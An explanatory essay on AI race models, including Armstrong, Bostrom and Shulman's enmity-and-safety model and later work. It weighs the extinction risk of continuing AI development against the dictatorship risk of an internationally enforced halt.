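*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

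Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A rival's success is worth −r when one's own is worth 1, so 1 − e = −r, and e equals 1 + r, the multiplier in the break-even condition.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the two successes differ in value by e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now x more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

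s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
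| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity makes a disaster more likely because a team will give up more safety to stop a rival from winning. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, since a team that is less likely to win has less to lose from making its AI unsafe. A higher μ, meaning that skill matters more relative to skimping on safety, always reduces the risk.

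Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level of at most its lead divided by the enmity, e. At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. Two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2 would take full precautions if neither knew any capabilities, but the chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both capabilities are public.

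This does not mean that secrecy is safer in practice. The model leaves out inspections and agreements, which both depend on information, and teams cannot change their safety levels in response to what they see others doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In that model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

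### When a rival's win is worse than disaster

Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave it outside the paper's scope. The two countries in the earlier example would have this preference, since their enmity is 1.5.

The formula for teams that know nothing can still be used there. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of e = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams with this enmity, the payoff is 0.25 times the chance that the winner's AI is safe. Each team can therefore expect 0.25 in a perfectly safe race and 0.225 at 90% safety, as in the example, but only about 0.08 at the one-third safety level the teams choose.

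A team with an enmity above 1 also doesn't want its rivals' AI to be safe. If a team with e = 0.5 discovered a safety technique that didn't slow development, it would share it with its rivals, but a team with e = 1.5 would keep it secret, because it prefers a rival's failure to a rival's success, even though the failure would kill its own members.

The runner-up also becomes more dangerous. When capabilities are public, it would rather win without precautions, even though that makes disaster certain, than let the leader succeed. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

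If enmity (e) is high enough, a team prefers certain disaster even to a perfectly safe race. With two teams, e must be above 2, which makes a rival's success worth less than −1. With five equally matched teams, e only has to be above 1.25, because each team has a four-in-five chance of losing. Someone who sees only one acceptable winner among many competitors can therefore prefer disaster to a safe race without thinking a rival's victory would be very bad.

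### Does a worse catastrophe make racers more careful?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. If a hastily built AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and somebody will certainly build it, a player who waits faces the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the prize. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when the player compares racing with waiting. In the terms used here, racing adds no extinction risk, so ε is 0 and the option passes whenever it makes defeat less likely.

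Tan calls the result a "suicide region", where players go ahead even though the expected outcome is negative. He finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He expects that smaller AI disasters would not deter players, since the winner would still take everything. He proposes making developers liable for the danger they impose on others or sharing the prize with the losers.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. In its model, two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, each state prefers to pause even if the other races. If the harm would be smaller, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader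 may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. If they think the harm would be small enough, both race.

The two models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint reduces the danger. Tan says his model differs from an earlier one in a similar way because the earlier one covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race in progress. If he is right, a pause is easiest to agree on early.

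Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state's payoff is at least 0 if it loses the race safely and negative if there is a catastrophe. Their results therefore do not cover a state that thinks its rival's victory would be worse than extinction. Warning such a state about extinction would be less persuasive, because it fears its rival's victory more. The results are most relevant to governments that regard defeat as a loss of power and wealth.

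The threat of disaster can be enough by itself to restrain firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms always race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A disaster ends both firms' profits, while a rival's progress only reduces a firm's profits, so r is again negative.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might matter in an invented scenario where three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the laboratories' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from the scenario and does not present it as a forecast. Comparing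 what happens when one laboratory slows down with what happens under a common rule is more informative, because a laboratory that slows down alone gets only part of the reduction while its rivals keep most of their speed.

### The case that a halt could entrench a dictatorship

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of several rival companies supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. Six companies signed an agreement with the White House on 29 September. Gan, writing in November, points out that it covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

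The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants governments to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and some kinds of research. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

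Opponents of a halt worry that whoever ran the controls would hold power over a resource that much of the economy depends on, and might use it to make their own rule permanent, especially if democracies were already weakening. The result could be worse than extinction. On this view, people who present a halt as a large gain in safety for a small delay are ignoring the risk of permanent rule.

These critics also reject the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can track uranium to a power station without asking how customers use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody knows a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting other users' privacy.

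Supporters of a halt admit that it could be intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring AI researchers' computers among the possible measures, and says only that home computers would "hopefully" be exempt. That exemption might not last, according to Scher and colleagues, because the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If this continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. They propose restricting research partly so that consumer computers never have to be monitored, but this would mean supervising researchers more closely.

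A temporary halt could leave behind lasting institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that great powers will agree to stronger global government to manage AI. Such a government might last for an extremely long time because it would have no outside competitors and AI would help enforce its constitution. Caplan gives a similar account of why a world regime could survive stagnation.

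The argument is stronger about how far the controls might reach than about whether they would be permanent. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would remain separate powers that distrust and inspect each other, whereas Caplan's regime has no rivals. Intrusive surveillance alone would not amount to stable totalitarianism. The controls would also have to help one government dominate the other, or help both entrench themselves at home and then cooperate against their own citizens, though neither is impossible.

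### The case that a halt lowers both risks

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the centralized chips, the monitoring and the lists of researchers, but argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give time to set up institutions that could prevent this. In the meantime, narrowly defined powers, transparency and control by several countries could reduce the danger of misuse.

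MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four futures: a negotiated halt, an American national project to build superintelligence first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It concludes that only the halt avoids unacceptable danger. It adds that the risk of authoritarian lock-in "seems relatively low" if countries build the controls together, but is more severe if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive advantage.

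That summary is more confident than the full report. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates each future "low", "mid" or "high" on several dangers. For loss of control over AI, it rates a halt "low" and the present course "high". For bad lock-in, it rates both "mid", and only the American project "high". On these ratings, a halt would greatly reduce the risk of extinction without clearly reducing the risk of tyranny, so the claim that it lowers both depends on the later arguments.

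Those arguments are also in some tension with MIRI's pessimism. A few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and MIRI thinks it probably won't. So the more certain someone is that superintelligence would kill everyone, the less she can claim that the present course leads to tyranny. Suppose continuing carries an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, and half of the remaining cases end in dictatorship. The risk of dictatorship is then 10%. If the chance of extinction is 95% instead, the risk of dictatorship falls to 2.5%. A halt with a 5% risk of dictatorship would lower that risk in the first case and raise it in the second. MIRI's conclusion still holds in both cases, because the large fall in extinction risk would outweigh a small rise in the risk of dictatorship.

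Delay could make a halt harder to impose and also weaken MIRI's case for a safe one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that spreading hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and that they might not notice when they had lost the ability. He recommends inexpensive steps now that would keep the option open. These steps may not avoid the dispute, because critics can reply that a dictator would want to inherit the ability to stop AI everywhere. Barnett and Scher acknowledge some risk of this and rely on careful design and control by several countries to reduce it.

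### A rival's victory as the dictatorship to avoid

Others accept that AI is dangerous but fear that an authoritarian country will win the race. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, and described AI companies as the next source of danger. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead AI development because the leading countries can shape its rules, and that democracies should not waste their current advantage in computing power.

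The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression and prepares for conflict. As in the two-country race, if China's leaders think an American victory would be disastrous for them, an American lead gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. The objection shows that an American plan has to allow for China's response, though it doesn't show that a Chinese victory would be harmless.

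The case for a halt also depends on whether one country halts or both do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Someone who favors a joint halt could reasonably reject a unilateral one, because it would remove little of the extinction risk and might let the country she fears win the race.

### Preferring extinction, and turning away from it

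In the 2026 essay *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace, who is sympathetic to MIRI, worries about how a halt would end. Governments would probably set it up, so they would also decide when to resume and who would control the resulting project. An authoritarian ruler could take over that project and, if the halt had given its researchers time to learn how to make a superintelligence obey, use the superintelligence to create a dystopia.

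One reply is that dictators tend to punish subordinates for bad news, which makes hard technical problems harder to solve, so a captured project might simply kill everyone. Tetraspace does not find this very reassuring. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko's false biology and harvests suffered, but he also employed physicists who built him an atomic bomb. People devoted to human survival might even serve a dictator loyally, fearing what would happen if someone less competent replaced them.

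The essay then asks whether it would be better for the world to end than to risk such a dictatorship. Even a person with little influence could act on that preference by discouraging donations to MIRI or withholding help from safety research. Tetraspace rejects the idea, partly because it relies on over-clever reasoning and amounts to deciding the fates of a great many people, and partly because nobody has to make the decision now. If a halt succeeds, the people who oppose tyranny can keep opposing it, and those alive when the halt ends will know more about the danger than anyone does today.

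This is the option-value argument applied to a halt, and it too works only if the people who inherit the choice would use it well. But the essay points out that a halt might last for decades, and that what people do in that time will affect how likely it is to end in tyranny. An estimate of δ made today therefore includes a guess about how hard later people will work to reduce it, which a single comparison of probabilities can miss.

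### The break-even condition applied to a halt

In this dispute, the risky option is to continue. A halt would remove an extinction risk, ε, and create an extra risk of permanent dictatorship, δ. If a halt makes dictatorship less likely, δ is negative. The three sets of figures below are invented to show how the disagreement works, and none of the writers above has endorsed them.

| | Supporter of a halt | Undecided person | Opponent of a halt |
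|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk added by continuing, ε | 20 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Dictatorship risk averted by continuing, δ | −2 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Badness ratio, r | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Limit on added extinction risk, δ(1 + r) | −4 points | 2 points | 16 points |
| Better option | Halt | Halt | Continue |

If the supporter thinks a halt lowers both risks, she can favor it whether or not she thinks dictatorship is worse than extinction. The halt is then better at any r above −1, and thinking dictatorship worse only strengthens her case. If she adopted the opponent's δ of four points, she would change her mind only if r were above 4.

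The opponent's position doesn't depend on dictatorship being worse than extinction either. He thinks a halt would add four points of dictatorship risk and remove only two points of extinction risk, so he would continue even at r = 0. But he would favour a halt if he accepted the supporter's estimate of ε, since 20 is more than 16, or if he came to think a halt reduced the risk of dictatorship.

The opponent's claimed four-point rise in the risk of permanent dictatorship is also large. Caplan's estimate of the total risk of a lasting totalitarian world government comes to about 0.5% per century. The opponent could answer that controls on AI would give such a regime an unusually good opportunity, but he would need to explain why it would be permanent. If a dictatorship arising from the halt had only a one-in-four chance of lasting, the chance of one arising at all would have to rise by 16 points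 to add four points to the risk of a permanent one.

For the undecided person, r matters more, because she should continue only if it is above 4.

The sides disagree first over δ, including whether it is positive at all, and then over ε, which depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone and how well a halt would work. If continuing carries a 25% risk of extinction and a halt has a 40% chance of lasting long enough to remove that risk, ε is 10 percentage points. A failed halt could still leave the monitoring in place, so δ might not shrink in proportion. The badness ratio comes third, and it settles the question only for people whose estimates of the two risks are fairly close.
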